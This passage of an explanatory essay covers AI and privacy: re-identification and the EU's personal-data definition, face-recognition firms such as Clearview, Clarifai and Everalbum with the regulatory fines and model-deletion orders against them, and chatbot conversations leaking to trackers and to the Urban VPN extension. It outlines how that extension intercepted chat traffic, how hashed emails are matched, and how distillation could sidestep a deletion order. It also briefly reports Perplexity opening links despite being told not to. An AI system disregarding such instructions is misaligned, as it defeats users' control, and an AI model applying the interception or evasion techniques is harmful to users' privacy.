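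Under this test, a chatbot company that still holds its users' account records can't exempt their conversations from the law by deleting names from a copy. A recipient without those records has a better argument that the conversations are anonymous, but AI weakens it. If an agent can identify a scientist in four minutes for less than 50 cents, identification no longer takes unreasonable effort, and a file that was anonymous for its holder a few years ago may now be personal data, even though its contents haven't changed. The argument is weaker still for files published on the open web, because some readers will certainly have the means to identify people.

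In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing the definition of personal data as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU rules on data. Information would not be personal data for a holder who could not reasonably identify the person, even if someone else, such as a later recipient, might be able to. A company could then treat conversations with names replaced by codes as outside the GDPR while passing them to someone better equipped to identify the writers.

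The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that the Commission presented the change as a response to the Court's ruling. But in a joint opinion of February 2026, the EU's data-protection authorities said the new wording went beyond the Court's case law and would significantly narrow the concept of personal data, according to LexisNexis' *EDPB and EDPS publish joint opinion opposing Digital Omnibus personal data changes*. They also opposed letting the Commission decide what still counts as personal data after pseudonymisation.

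The member states sided with the authorities. On 21 October 2026, the Council of the EU agreed to keep the current definition and add standards for pseudonymisation (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that the data-protection authorities would give technical and legal guidance on these standards, and that the agreement would make it easier to train AI on personal data. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the agreement.

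The European Parliament has not yet adopted its position, which Rudl expects in February 2027, and the two institutions must then negotiate a final text with the Commission. *EU digital reform shouldn't amend personal data definition, says key lawmaker* (Tar, 2026) reports that Marina Kaljurand, one of the members leading Parliament's work on the package, has also said the definition should stay as it is. The current definition will therefore probably survive, and the argument is likely to move to the pseudonymisation standards. If those standards underestimate what a search agent can do, they could still let a good deal of coded data through.

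## Face recognition built from photos shared for other reasons

A photograph of a stranger is also a record without a name, and face recognition can often identify the person by matching it to a labelled photo of them, such as a portrait on a school's staff page. The labelled photo serves the same purpose as the voter roll did for Sweeney. Companies needed huge numbers of faces to build this software, and many came from photos that people had posted for friends, put on a dating profile or uploaded for safekeeping.

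### How software puts a name to a face

The software finds the face in the picture, then crops and straightens it. A neural network turns the cropped image into an embedding of perhaps 512 numbers, which will be close to the embeddings of other photos of the same person, whatever the lighting, hairstyle or angle. The software measures the distance from the new embedding to every stored one and shows the user the nearest faces, often with links to the web pages they came from, where the user can read the person's name.

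The network has to learn which differences between photos to ignore. One common training method uses three photos at a time: *a* and *p*, which show the same person, and *n*, which shows somebody else. The program adjusts the network's weights until

*d*(*a*, *p*) + *m* < *d*(*a*, *n*)

where *d* is the distance between two embeddings and *m* is a safety margin. After millions of such adjustments, the network can also tell apart people it has never seen. Training requires several photos of each person and some way to know which photos belong together, but it doesn't require names. An account number is enough, which makes dating profiles and family albums very good training material.

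The search database needs something that leads to each person's name, but one clear photo of each person may be enough. Nobody can use the software to find a person whose photos were used only to train the network, and deleting those photos after training doesn't change how the network works. If a person's photo is in the search database, any customer can find them until the company deletes their entry. Using photos to train the network is secondary use for training, while using them in the search database is secondary use for running an AI function.

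Somebody could photograph the teacher with multiple sclerosis as she leaves a specialist clinic. If her school's staff page is in the database, a search could return her name and workplace, and the photographer would already have a good idea of her illness from the clinic. This could happen even if she had never written about her illness online, and she can't change her face as she might change a username.

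Large databases also produce more false matches. Suppose the software wrongly accepts one comparison in a billion. Searching a list of 10,000 faces would produce a false match about once in 100,000 searches, while searching 60 billion photos would produce an average of 60 per search, although several might be photos of the same lookalike. A stricter cut-off would remove many of these but would also miss genuine matches from blurred camera footage, so a sensible customer treats the results as leads to check.

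### Clearview AI and the open web

Clearview AI, an American company that became widely known in 2020, built its search database from the open web. Its crawlers, programs that visit web pages automatically, collect images of human faces along with additional information, according to *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc* (Williams, Church and Butler, 2025), a British tribunal decision. In 2024 the Dutch data-protection authority put the database at more than 30 billion photos, Hunton reports. By March 2025 the National Law Review put the figure at more than 60 billion, from sources including social media, news sites and the payment app Venmo. Police officers upload a photo and receive possible matches.

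The people in the photos had agreed, at most, to the terms of the sites where the photos appeared. Clearview had no relationship with them and never asked for their consent. Twitter and Google told Clearview in 2020 to stop copying photos from their sites. According to TechCentral.ie, the Dutch authority also found that Clearview didn't properly inform people and didn't cooperate when they asked to see their data. Most people in the database therefore have no practical way to find out they are in it.

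Clearview reduces the practical obscurity of photos that are already public. Someone who put a wedding photo online let people who knew where to look see her face, but a police officer using Clearview can start from a picture of her face and find the photo. Clearview stresses that it collects only what is already public, which reasonably answers the charge that it published a secret but not the objection about practical obscurity.

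Clearview also told the Dutch authority that it served only intelligence and investigation agencies outside the European Union, Fortune (2024) reports. When the authority announced its fine, Clearview's chief legal officer called the decision "unlawful, devoid of due process and is unenforceable", according to Claims Journal's *Clearview AI Fined $33.7M by Dutch Data Protection Watchdog* (2024). The decision has so far proved unenforceable.

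| Regulator | Decision | Fine | Since then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 2022 | €20 million | No public sign of payment |
| Greece | 2022 | €20 million | No public sign of payment |
| France | 2022 | €20 million | A further fine in May 2023 for failing to pay |
| United Kingdom | 2022 | £7.5 million | Still in the courts |
| Netherlands | 2024 | €30.5 million | Unpaid in mid-2025, with up to €5.1 million in further penalties accruing |

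The four EU fines total €90.5 million before the extra penalties. The Dutch authority found that Clearview had no legal basis for processing the data of people in the Netherlands (EDPB, *Dutch Supervisory Authority imposes a fine on Clearview*). Clearview lost its right to appeal by not objecting in time, but that makes little difference because it has no European office or assets to seize. *Dutch DPA Fines Clearview AI €30.5 Million for Illegal Data Collection* (Werner, 2024, updated August 2025) reports that the fine was still unpaid.

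Regulators have more power over Clearview's customers than over Clearview itself. The Dutch authority warned Dutch organisations that using the service is illegal, and Sweden's regulator fined the Swedish police in 2021 for using it. Such measures can keep Clearview out of the European market, but they don't remove Europeans' faces from its database. In October 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint against the company and its managers. The managers may be easier to pressure than the company because a criminal case could restrict their travel to Europe.

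The British case is about whether UK data-protection law applies to Clearview. The Information Commissioner, the UK's data-protection regulator, fined the company and ordered it to stop collecting UK residents' data and delete what it had. A tribunal decided in 2023 that the Commissioner had no jurisdiction. A higher tribunal allowed the Commissioner's appeal in part in October 2025, and the Court of Appeal heard Clearview's challenge on 19 to 21 October 2026. It does not appear to have ruled yet.

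British data-protection law covers a foreign company if its processing relates to monitoring the behaviour of people in the UK. *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026) reports Clearview's argument that its technology doesn't monitor behaviour. This is plausible for a single search, from which an officer learns only who is in a picture, but less plausible for the whole service, because the results for one face can include photos taken over many years that show where the person went and who was with them.

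Clearview also argues that the law does not cover its work because its clients are foreign states, according to *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026). Rijo's only source for this argument was Privacy International, a charity that opposes it. The charity replies that immunity belongs to governments and does not extend to private contractors. It also says that if the judges find that Clearview itself monitors people, the company will lose whatever they decide about its clients. If Clearview wins, a company abroad could index every face in Britain and sell searches to foreign police without answering to the British regulator.

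Burt also reports that Clearview warned a deletion order could end its business. This may be because a photo seldom shows where the person in it lives, so the company can't easily remove British residents and keep everyone else. Clearview created this difficulty by collecting faces without finding out whose they were.

### The Illinois settlement

American plaintiffs could use a stronger law, Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, which requires a company to get written consent before collecting a scan of someone's face. People can sue for $1,000 per negligent violation and $5,000 per reckless or intentional one. Clearview had millions of faces in its database, so its possible liability was far more than it could pay.

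The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil-rights group, settled its case against Clearview in 2022. Clearview agreed to stop selling database access to most private companies, and to Illinois police for five years. The settlement has probably changed Clearview's conduct more than all the European fines.

A separate class action joined suits from several states. It had a nationwide class and subclasses for Illinois, California, New York and Virginia, according to *Take It at Face Value* in the University of Miami Law Review. In June 2024 the two sides agreed that, instead of cash, Clearview would give up 23% of its value if it sold shares to the public or another company bought it. The plaintiffs' lawyers accepted this because the company had little money. Investment and government contracts had dried up during the litigation, Biometric Update reports, and other creditors would have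 been paid first in a bankruptcy.

The parties valued Clearview at about $225 million, which made the stake worth about $52 million. Split among 200 million people, that would be about 26 cents each, although only people who filed claims would have received anything. The settlement also let Clearview keep scraping. Public Citizen, a consumer group that represented objectors, argued that the settlement required class members to endorse the activity they had called unlawful. Class members would have gained from every new contract Clearview signed. A bipartisan group of states wanted everyone in the nationwide class to at least be able to opt out of the database, according to Bloomberg Law's *Clearview AI Biometric Deal Faces Renewed Pushback From States* (2025).

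A district judge approved the settlement in March 2025, but a federal appeals court threw out that approval on 13 July 2026. Judge Hamilton (2026), writing for the court, found fault with the negotiations, which gave much more to residents of the favoured states than to the nationwide class. Maatman, Ryan and Zmick (2026), in *Seventh Circuit Undoes Novel Privacy Class Settlement*, explain that the nationwide class had no separate representatives to argue for its share. The court saw no inherent problem with paying people in equity or with leaving out a ban on scraping. The case has gone back to the district court, so older accounts that describe the settlement as final are out of date.

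Clearview's finances may look better in the next round of talks. Cushing and Masnick of the site Techdirt list it among the surveillance suppliers on which the US immigration agency ICE spends heavily. A ruling or settlement that removed people from Clearview's database would now also affect immigration enforcement.

The 2022 agreement binds only Clearview, and the public can use other services such as PimEyes, which lets anyone upload a face and see web pages where it appears. Vlačihová's *60 miliard tváří*, a Czech article on both companies, concludes that Europe's enforcement tools are working poorly in the Clearview case. In 2024 two Harvard students showed how little more a stalker would need. They streamed video from Meta's camera glasses to a program that ran faces through PimEyes and then looked up names and home addresses, sometimes while they were talking to the person. They did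 not release the program. Meta has since written face-recognition software for its glasses but has not released it. In September 2026 two parents and their children, from Illinois and California, sued the company over the software, according to AV Club's *More parents sue Meta over how it treats their children*. Wider use of such software would make it easier to identify people on the street without their noticing, because looking at someone through glasses is less obvious than pointing a phone at them.

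### OkCupid's gift to Clarifai

In September 2014 Matthew Zeiler, the founder of the AI company Clarifai, wrote in an email to a founder of the dating site OkCupid that OkCupid "must have a HUGE amount of awesome data for this", according to Reuters' *AI company deleted OkCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026). OkCupid gave Clarifai nearly three million user photos, along with demographic and location information, and Clarifai used them to train face recognition. Clarifai's products also estimate age, race and sex, and a dating profile provides those labels along with the photo.

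OkCupid and Clarifai had no business relationship. *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief*, filed by the US consumer-protection regulator, the Federal Trade Commission, alleges that OkCupid gave Clarifai the photos because OkCupid's founders had personally invested in the company. OkCupid's president and chief technology officer were directly involved in the transfer. The companies signed no agreement, and nothing restricted what Clarifai could do with the photos.

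Clarifai did not pay for the data, so this was not a sale in the everyday sense. But the definition of unauthorised sale includes "other value", and OkCupid's founders stood to gain if better data made Clarifai more valuable. That gain would have gone to the founders, not to OkCupid itself.

OkCupid's privacy policy in 2014 said it would share personal information only with service providers, business partners, related companies or the authorities, unless it first told users and let them opt out. Clarifai was in none of these categories, and OkCupid did not tell its users. When the New York Times was about to report the transfer in 2019, OkCupid and its parent, Match, prepared a statement denying that they had given any help. When users asked, OkCupid replied that any implication it had released their information to Clarifai "is false". The FTC went to court in 2022 to get documents for its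 investigation. Biometric Update reports that the FTC's petition accused Match of withholding nearly every relevant internal message by claiming legal privilege.

The case ended on 30 March 2026 with a settlement in which OkCupid and Match neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026) bars them for 20 years from misrepresenting how they handle personal data. It doesn't require anyone to pay or delete anything. The FTC had no power to impose a penalty for a first offence of this kind, but the order is still light. Venable's *FTC OkCupid Settlement* (2026) notes that, unlike many earlier FTC privacy orders, it has no compliance programme and no duty to notify users. An OkCupid user from 2014 could have had her photo in a face-recognition training set for over a decade without hearing about it from the company.

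On 7 April, eleven and a half years after the email, Clarifai certified to the FTC that it had deleted the data. On 16 April it told the office of Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, that it had deleted any models trained on the photos. It also said it had not shared the data with third parties. The FTC had not accused Clarifai of wrongdoing. Clarifai didn't answer Reuters' questions about how many models it had deleted or how long it had used them.

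Jordan Stein, an Illinois user, had already brought a proposed class action against Clarifai in 2020. A judge dismissed it in 2021 because Stein hadn't shown that the company specifically targeted Illinois. According to Bloomberg Law's *Clarifai Accused of Scraping Biometric Data from OKCupid Photos* (2022), Stein sued again in Delaware, where Clarifai is incorporated.

People whose photos were used to train a model also have trouble proving it. Meta faces a proposed class action in Illinois that accuses it of training AI on Facebook and Instagram users' facial data. Law360's *Meta Looks To Toss Facial Data AI Training Claims* reports that Meta wants the case dismissed, arguing in part that the plaintiffs can't show it used their specific photos. A person in Clearview's database could in principle prove they are in it by running a search, but no search reveals whose photos trained a model.

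### Everalbum and its own customers' albums

Everalbum's app, Ever, stored and organised users' photos in the cloud. In February 2017 it added a feature called Friends, which grouped photos by the faces in them and let users tag people by name. The US FTC alleged that the company turned on face recognition by default. From July 2018 Everalbum said it wouldn't use face recognition unless the user chose it, but this was true only in the European Union, Illinois, Texas and Washington. Everyone else had it switched on and couldn't turn it off until April 2019.

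All three states had laws on biometric data, so the company seems to have been able to ask for consent where the law required it.

Everalbum also sold face recognition to other companies. Between September 2017 and August 2019 it combined millions of faces from users' photos with public datasets to make four new datasets for developing its technology. The network trained on one of these ran the Friends feature and also went into the product for business customers. Grouping users' own pictures is close to what they signed up for, but using those pictures to build a product for other companies is secondary use for training.

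Everalbum didn't give its customers any users' photos or personal information, and it explained the technology more plainly than most companies do. MediaPost's *Everalbum Will Delete Facial Recognition Data To Settle FTC Complaint* quotes the company's notice, which described a face embedding as "a string of numbers". But the notice also treated turning on the feature as confirmation that everyone in the user's photos had approved. Few users would ask every guest at a birthday party for approval, and the people in the background had no account through which to object.

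Everalbum had also promised to delete the photos of people who deactivated their accounts. According to the FTC, it had deleted none of them by October 2019.

### Destroying the model as well as the data

The Everalbum settlement, which the FTC announced in January 2021 and made final that May, required the company to delete the photos and videos from deactivated accounts, the face embeddings of users who hadn't given express consent, and any face-recognition models or algorithms it had developed with users' photos or videos. The law firm Weil notes that the order covers models built "in whole or in part" from user data. The settlement included no fine.

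An order to delete only the photos would have had almost no effect on the company, because its network worked without them. Skadden (2021), another law firm, asked whether a company should be allowed to keep models that do not themselves contain the data. According to the JOLT Digest, Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, thought it should not, and called the requirement to delete the models an "important course correction" after settlements that had let companies keep their algorithms.

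Ordering a company to destroy a model trained on faces used without consent can be disproportionate. Everalbum's datasets mixed users' faces with public ones, and a company would have to delete a model trained on ten million faces even if only a few thousand were used without consent. But companies can avoid this by keeping the data separate or asking for consent first, and a remedy that depended on the share of bad data would encourage them to dilute it. Regulators often can't fine a first offender, so destroying the model may be the only serious penalty available.

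The Washington Legal Foundation (2021) described this as apparently the first FTC order to cover work product made from wrongly obtained data, but a 2019 order against Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that harvested Facebook profiles, had already covered algorithms. The FTC later used the remedy several more times.

| Company and year | What the FTC objected to | What the company had to destroy, besides data |
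|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica, 2019 | Collecting Facebook users' data by deception | Algorithms and equations derived from it |
| Everalbum, 2021 | Face recognition without proper consent | Face embeddings, models and algorithms |
| WW International, 2022 | Collecting children's data through a weight-loss app without parental consent | Models and algorithms built with it |
| Edmodo, 2023 | Collecting schoolchildren's data without valid consent | Models and algorithms built with it |
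| Ring, 2023 | Letting staff view customers' home videos, and training on them | Models and algorithms derived from the videos |
| Rite Aid, 2023 | Face recognition that wrongly flagged shoppers as thieves | Algorithms developed from the shoppers' images |

Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, also had to tell other companies to delete the images and algorithms. Any customer or partner with a copy of a model can keep using it after the developer deletes the original. An FTC settlement binds the company that signed it and people acting with it, so it has limited force against a customer who had already bought a copy in good faith. If the developer has released the weights publicly, nobody can get all the copies back. Deletion works much better when customers only send pictures to the developer's server, because deleting the model there ends the service for everyone.

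A company can also transfer a model's ability to a new model without copying the file. It can run the old network on a new set of lawfully obtained photos, record the embeddings, and train a new network to reproduce them. The new network has never processed a user's photo, but it has learned from a network that did. The old network could also sort millions of unlabelled pictures by person, creating a training set that would have taken people years to label. Wording like "in whole or in part" could arguably cover a network trained in these ways. But a regulator would first have to know that the network existed, and an outsider who examined its weights would probably find no sign of where its ability came from.

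Regulators mostly rely on the company's word that it has complied. Everalbum, which had by then shut the Ever app and renamed itself Paravision, said it had deleted the data and algorithms before the order became final, according to Biometric Update's *FTC to publish compliance report on biometric privacy settlement with Paravision*. The FTC promised to publish a report on the company's compliance. Paravision went on selling face recognition, which suggests it could afford to replace what it lost, but a small company with one model might not survive the same order.

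An order to destroy a network also matters far more for some systems than for others. Everalbum had trained a network on its users' photos, so destroying the network made sense. If Clearview replaced its network with one trained only on photos of consenting volunteers, its customers could still find the teacher, because her photo would still be in the search database. Helping her would require deleting her photo and its embedding, and banning Clearview from collecting the photo again from the school's website.

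## Chatbot conversations passed to data brokers and advertisers' trackers

A chatbot conversation can reach an outside company while the user is still typing, without anyone at the chatbot company deciding to send it, whereas OkCupid's executives arranged the transfer of their users' photos to Clarifai. Sometimes a browser extension, a small add-on program the user has installed, copies the conversation. In other cases, the chatbot's own website contains trackers that report to analytics and advertising companies. An extension can copy the whole conversation, while a tracker usually gets a title, a link or the user's latest question.

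### Urban VPN Proxy

Urban VPN Proxy is a free browser extension that people install for privacy. A virtual private network (VPN) passes internet traffic through another computer so that websites and the user's internet provider learn less about the user. In December 2025 the security company Koi reported that the extension had been copying its users' conversations with AI chatbots since July. The Chrome version had more than 6 million users and an average rating of 4.7 stars.

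A browser extension can run its own code inside the pages a user visits if the user grants permission at installation. Translation tools and ad blockers need this ability. Urban VPN Proxy detected when a tab showed a chatbot and inserted a script written for that site. Web pages exchange data with their servers through two standard browser functions. The script replaced both with versions that did the same job but passed the data through its own code first, so it captured each question before the browser encrypted it and each answer before the page displayed it. Another part of the extension then compressed the questions, answers, times and conversation numbers and sent them to Urban VPN's servers.

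Encryption couldn't prevent this, because it protects data only in transit and the extension ran inside the page. The copying continued even when the user switched the VPN off. No setting disabled it, so users could stop it only by uninstalling the extension.

Koi counts ten targeted chatbots and names eight: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot, Perplexity, DeepSeek, Grok and Meta AI. It found the same code in three other products from the same publisher, including an ad blocker. Each of the four products had versions for Chrome and Microsoft Edge. Together the eight extensions had just over 8 million users, but fewer people must have been affected, because some will have installed more than one and others never used a chatbot.

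Koi gives no count of conversations. If one user in ten had one conversation a week between 9 July, when the new code arrived, and mid-December, the total would be about 18 million. OpenAI had to hand over a similar number, 20 million, in the copyright suit, but a court order restricted how the newspapers' lawyers could use them.

Urban VPN's operator is affiliated with BiScience, a data broker. John Tuckner of the security company Secure Annex and other researchers had earlier found that BiScience collected the browsing histories of millions of people, tied them to lasting device identifiers, and sold products based on them. Koi sells a service that detects harmful extensions, so it benefits from alarming reports. But its account of the code is specific, and other researchers can check it by downloading an extension and reading the code themselves.

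### What users and the stores knew

Urban VPN disclosed the collection, but its wording varied from place to place. A prompt shown to new users during set-up listed "ChatAI communication" among the things the extension processed to protect them. Far into its privacy policy, the company said that it collected users' prompts and the chatbot's answers, and added, "We also disclose the AI prompts for marketing analytics purposes." On the Chrome Web Store page, where people decide whether to install the extension, the developer declared that users' data were "Not being sold to third parties", apart from approved uses.

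People who had installed the extension before July 2025 never saw the new prompt, because browsers update extensions automatically. The company also advertised a feature that warned users before they gave a chatbot personal details such as an email address. According to Koi, the extension copied conversations whether or not this feature was on. It could have warned the teacher with multiple sclerosis about typing her email address while sending her whole conversation to Urban VPN.

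Seven of the eight extensions carried a "Featured" badge, which Google and Microsoft give to extensions that meet their standards. Google says that its staff review every extension before awarding the badge. Its rules forbid developers to sell user data to data brokers or advertising platforms, so it had clear grounds for removing these extensions. Yet both stores still offered all eight on the night of 16 December, as Goodin (2025) reported in *Browser extensions with 8 million users collect extended AI conversations*. The code, which copied from several chatbots including Google's own, had by then been in circulation for five months.

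A similar case came to light in July 2026. *Шпион в браузере* (Гайдамашко, 2026) relays a report by the security site CyberPress on Prompt Optimizer – SecondBrain, a Chrome extension with about 100,000 users that promised to improve their prompts. The extension copied messages and answers on nine services, including the version of Copilot that companies use for internal work. It set the user's consent to "on" each time it started, although its store page stated that it collected no data. The developer encrypted the copies but held the key. The report shows that the data was collected secretly, but not that the developer sold it.

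Genuine AI assistant extensions can also pass on personal data. Researchers at the University of California, Davis, tested nine, including Monica, Merlin and Microsoft's Copilot. Their paper, *Big Help or Big Brother?*, reports that the assistants often collected sensitive information and sent it to trackers as well as their own servers. Avoiding suspicious VPNs therefore doesn't remove the risk, because any extension that can read a page can read a conversation on it.

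### Trackers that read the title of a chat

When a teacher with multiple sclerosis asks a chatbot whether she can keep working, it gives the conversation a title, such as "Teaching with multiple sclerosis", so that she can find it again. Many services also use that title as the title of the web page. Trackers have collected page titles for years, because on a shop's site a title such as "Men's Running Shoes" shows the owner which products people look at. On a chatbot's site, the same code collects a summary of the conversation.

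Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues (2026), in *Penny for Your Prompts*, tested how often chatbot services send conversations to trackers. They opened accounts with 42 services, 25 general-purpose and 17 for health, law or education. They entered prompts suited to each type, such as a question about local dentists for the general-purpose services and one about immigration status for the legal ones. They recorded everything the browser sent out and searched the recordings for the prompts and conversation titles. Of the 42 services, 21 sent conversation titles to trackers, and nine sent the user's exact words. Both totals count iAsk twice, as a study tool and as a companion.

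The team also used a modified browser that logs everything a script reads. Google Analytics and most of the other trackers read the page's title directly. Microsoft's Clarity, which lets a site's owner replay what visitors saw, reads all the text on the page. On two services, it collected the user's question from the typing box before a title existed. You.com, a search and chat service, put the question in the page's web address, so any tracker that recorded the address received the question. Each prompt there triggered an average of 92 requests to Google containing the user's words.

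In a retest of nine services, one action at a time, six sent the conversation's title or the prompt to trackers as soon as the user submitted a question. All nine sent a title when the user reopened an earlier conversation, because the trackers treated each conversation as a new page. A privacy audit that stopped after one prompt would therefore have missed the disclosures by three of the nine. On Writesonic, a writing tool, even deleting a conversation sent its title to Google Analytics.

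### From a title to a person

Trackers usually link what they collect to a cookie, a small file in the browser that holds a lasting code. The conversations are then pseudonymous, and a company can add each new conversation title to the same profile without knowing whose it is. An email address can reveal the person's name.

Of the 21 services that sent titles, 19 also sent the user's email address to a tracker company, and for 15 of them the same company received both. For six of the eight general-purpose services among these, the team could see that the two were linked, because the email and title were sent in the same request or because both requests carried the same code. In the other cases, the recipient would have to match them using something less certain, such as the user's IP address. AI Lawyer, a legal assistant, sent the title and email together to both Meta and ByteDance, the owner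 of TikTok.

Many of the services sent the email as a hash, a scrambled string that nobody can easily turn back into the address. But the same method always turns the same address into the same string. An advertising company that already knows the teacher's email can compute its hash and look for a match, as Cornelißen (2026) explains in *KI-Chats geben Gesprächsdaten an Tracker weiter*. Unlike matching people by what they write, this form of deanonymisation involves hardly any guessing, because identical hashes almost certainly come from the same address.

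About 40% of requests from specialised services went to trackers, compared with 22% from general ones. The health chatbots did better than the rest. Of the seven tested, only iAsk's companion mode sent conversation text to a tracker. It sent a prompt about anxiety and sleeplessness, and the user's email without hashing it.

The team ran only one session for each set-up, over two weeks in May 2026, which the conference's reviewers noted as a weakness. Companies add and remove trackers, so a list of offenders from May may already be wrong. The total is more likely too low than too high, because browser recordings can't show what a chatbot company's own servers pass on afterwards.

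### Refusing cookies

*Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker*, by Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues at the IMDEA Networks institute in Madrid, covers fewer services but tests what users can do to protect themselves. The researchers examined the websites of nine well-known chatbots and the Android apps that eight of them offer. They ignored, rejected or accepted cookies in turn, and compared guest, free and paid accounts.

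| | Bekos and colleagues | Oliveira and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Services | 42 websites | 9 websites and 8 Android apps |
| Place and date | United States, May 2026 | Spain, May 2026 |
| Cookie banner | Accepted | Ignored, rejected and accepted in turn |
| What counted | A title or prompt sent to a company other than the chatbot's owner | A link, title, prompt or screenshot sent to an advertising or analytics service, even one with the same owner as the chatbot |
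| Result | 21 sent titles and 9 sent prompts | 6 websites and 3 apps sent at least one of these |

The definitions explain why the two lists of services differ. Gemini sent conversation titles to a tracker, according to *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok* (Zahn, 2026), but Bekos and colleagues didn't count it because its owner, Google, also owns the most common trackers. They also left out Claude because its trackers received links to conversations, not titles or prompts. Chatbots pass on links more often than anything else. In an earlier study of 20 chatbots, *Tracking Conversations* (Jazlan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 15 sent the conversation's web address to at least one outside company, PPC Land reports. One of them, the image generator SeaArt, sent it to twelve.

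Refusing non-essential cookies did not always stop tracking. Rijo (2026), in *6 of 9 AI chatbots pass chat titles or links to trackers*, reports that 80.8% of the outside services remained active after testers refused these cookies, though this includes services of every kind, some of which may have good reasons to run. More relevant to privacy, Cornelißen reports that trackers kept collecting data after a refusal on four of the nine chatbots. Paying for an account made no clear difference.

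The effect of rejecting cookies varied a lot between companies, according to LeakyLM, the project page where the IMDEA team published its first results in May. If a user accepted all cookies on Claude, Anthropic's servers were set up to forward events, with the user's email address and the link to the conversation, to eleven advertising and analytics platforms, including Meta, TikTok and Google. An ad blocker can't stop this because the data never go directly from the browser to those companies. Rejecting cookies stopped the forwarding, but Claude still sent the email address and current link to Intercom, a customer-support company, about every two minutes. ChatGPT sent the chat titles of logged-in free users to Google Analytics whatever cookie choice they made, and Grok did the same for all users.

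### When a link opens the whole conversation

A link to a conversation reveals little if only the account's owner can open it, but anyone with a link to a Grok conversation could read it unless the user had changed the settings. Perplexity also made the conversations of people without an account public. A company that received a link to one of these conversations could have read the whole conversation. When someone shared a Grok conversation, the page also sent TikTok's tracker a screenshot of the conversation and some of its text.

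The defence that a link is only "metadata" fails for Grok but works fairly well elsewhere. In *LeakyLM*, an online critique of the first report, ndurner argues that the report was more dramatic than its evidence allowed, because only Grok and some Perplexity settings gave trackers a way to read conversations. Trackers received links and identifiers from ChatGPT and Claude, and also conversation titles from ChatGPT. ndurner accepts that this is a privacy problem but objects to the word "leaking". The criticism is fair about access, but a title such as "Teaching with multiple sclerosis" reveals the main fact without anyone opening the conversation.

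The IMDEA team says it has no evidence that trackers read the conversations. It planted test links in some Grok chats, and over the following hours and days they were opened from 70 IP addresses in 14 countries. Something had therefore processed the text, but an IP address doesn't show who was behind it. It could have been xAI's own systems, since Perplexity opened links that the team put in its prompts, even when told not to.

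### How the companies and regulators responded

Bekos and colleagues reported their findings to the companies. TheLawGPT, a legal assistant, changed its tracker's settings and fixed the leak. Manus, Kimi, QuillBot and SciSpace passed the findings to their teams, and Genspark and ChatOn acknowledged them. Before the study was finished, ChatGPT and Grok had already removed the trackers that collected conversation titles. These changes suggest that the leaks weren't essential to those companies' businesses.

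The IMDEA team notified xAI on 17 April 2026 and had received no reply by September, when Grok's links were still public. Perplexity stopped sending links to Meta on 3 April, three days after a user filed a proposed class action against Perplexity, Meta and Google. Users filed two more against OpenAI in May. All three complaints allege that trackers passed on what people discussed with the chatbots. In August OpenAI added a passage about third-party trackers to its privacy policy, though the researchers don't know whether their work prompted it.

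The team also reported its findings to data-protection authorities in the EU and Britain. Spain's authority asked for the subject to be discussed at a June meeting of the European Data Protection Board, where the national authorities coordinate. Del Castillo (2026) reports in *Investigadores españoles demuestran que ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude y otras IA filtran datos* that European authorities were examining the findings in late September.

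### Sale, leak and routine sharing

Several companies in Bekos and colleagues' study state in their privacy notices that they don't sell users' data or share it for targeted advertising. Whether that is true depends on what "sell" means. The California Consumer Privacy Act, an influential American privacy law, defines a sale as passing personal information to a third party "for monetary or other valuable consideration".

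California's privacy law defines a sale of personal data as an exchange for money or "other valuable consideration". The state's attorney general applied the second part of that definition to trackers in a 2022 case against the cosmetics chain Sephora. Sephora had let other companies collect data about visitors to its site in return for analytics and better-targeted advertising. The attorney general treated this as a sale that Sephora hadn't disclosed to its customers, and Sephora agreed to pay $1.2 million. Since 2023 the law has also covered "sharing", which means passing on data to target advertising based on a person's activity across different sites, even if nothing is given in return.

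A company doesn't sell data when it gives them to a service provider, a contractor that may use them only for the company's own purposes. Error monitoring and customer support normally fall into this group. Such routine sharing can still be excessive. The IMDEA team argues that telling Intercom which conversation a Claude user has open, when the user has never opened the support window, may break the European rule against processing more data than necessary. Google Analytics may or may not count as a service provider, because Google offers settings that limit its use of the data, and outsiders can't see which contract a chatbot company has signed. California also doesn't treat the transfer of a whole customer database in a merger or bankruptcy as a sale.

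Bekos and colleagues think that most of the title leaks were inadvertent, because developers had installed standard trackers without considering what a page title contains on a chatbot's site. That is plausible for a small service but harder to believe of a large one with a privacy team. If a chatbot company receives advertising services in exchange for visitors' data, that is probably a sale under California law, even if nobody meant the data to include the titles. In 2025 the health website Healthline agreed to pay $1.55 million after California's attorney general alleged, among other things, that it had given advertisers the titles of articles that suggested a reader's diagnosis. Someone might read an article about multiple sclerosis only because a friend has it, whereas the title of the teacher's chat comes from what she wrote about herself.

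Urban VPN's case is much closer to what people usually mean by a sale, and looks more like the car-makers' sales of driving records than a badly configured tracker. A company affiliated with a data broker collected the conversations and told users in its policy that it disclosed prompts for marketing.

### Whether users agreed

California law lets a company sell an adult's personal information without consent if it gives notice and lets people opt out, including through a signal that some browsers send automatically. The company needs permission first only for children under 16. So a chatbot company may have lawfully sold the teacher's data without her agreement, provided that it told her and she didn't object. People have no reason to opt out if a company denies selling their data.

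When the law does require consent, as when a company wants to resume selling the data of someone who opted out, accepting broad terms of use doesn't count, and neither does agreement obtained through a misleading design. A different California law, on eavesdropping, requires the consent of everyone in a confidential conversation and allows people to claim $5,000 per violation. In August 2025 a San Francisco jury found that Meta had broken this law by collecting information from users of Flo, a period-tracking app. Flo's maker, which had put Meta's tracker in the app, settled before the jury decided. The verdict matters for chatbots because it held the company that received the data responsible.

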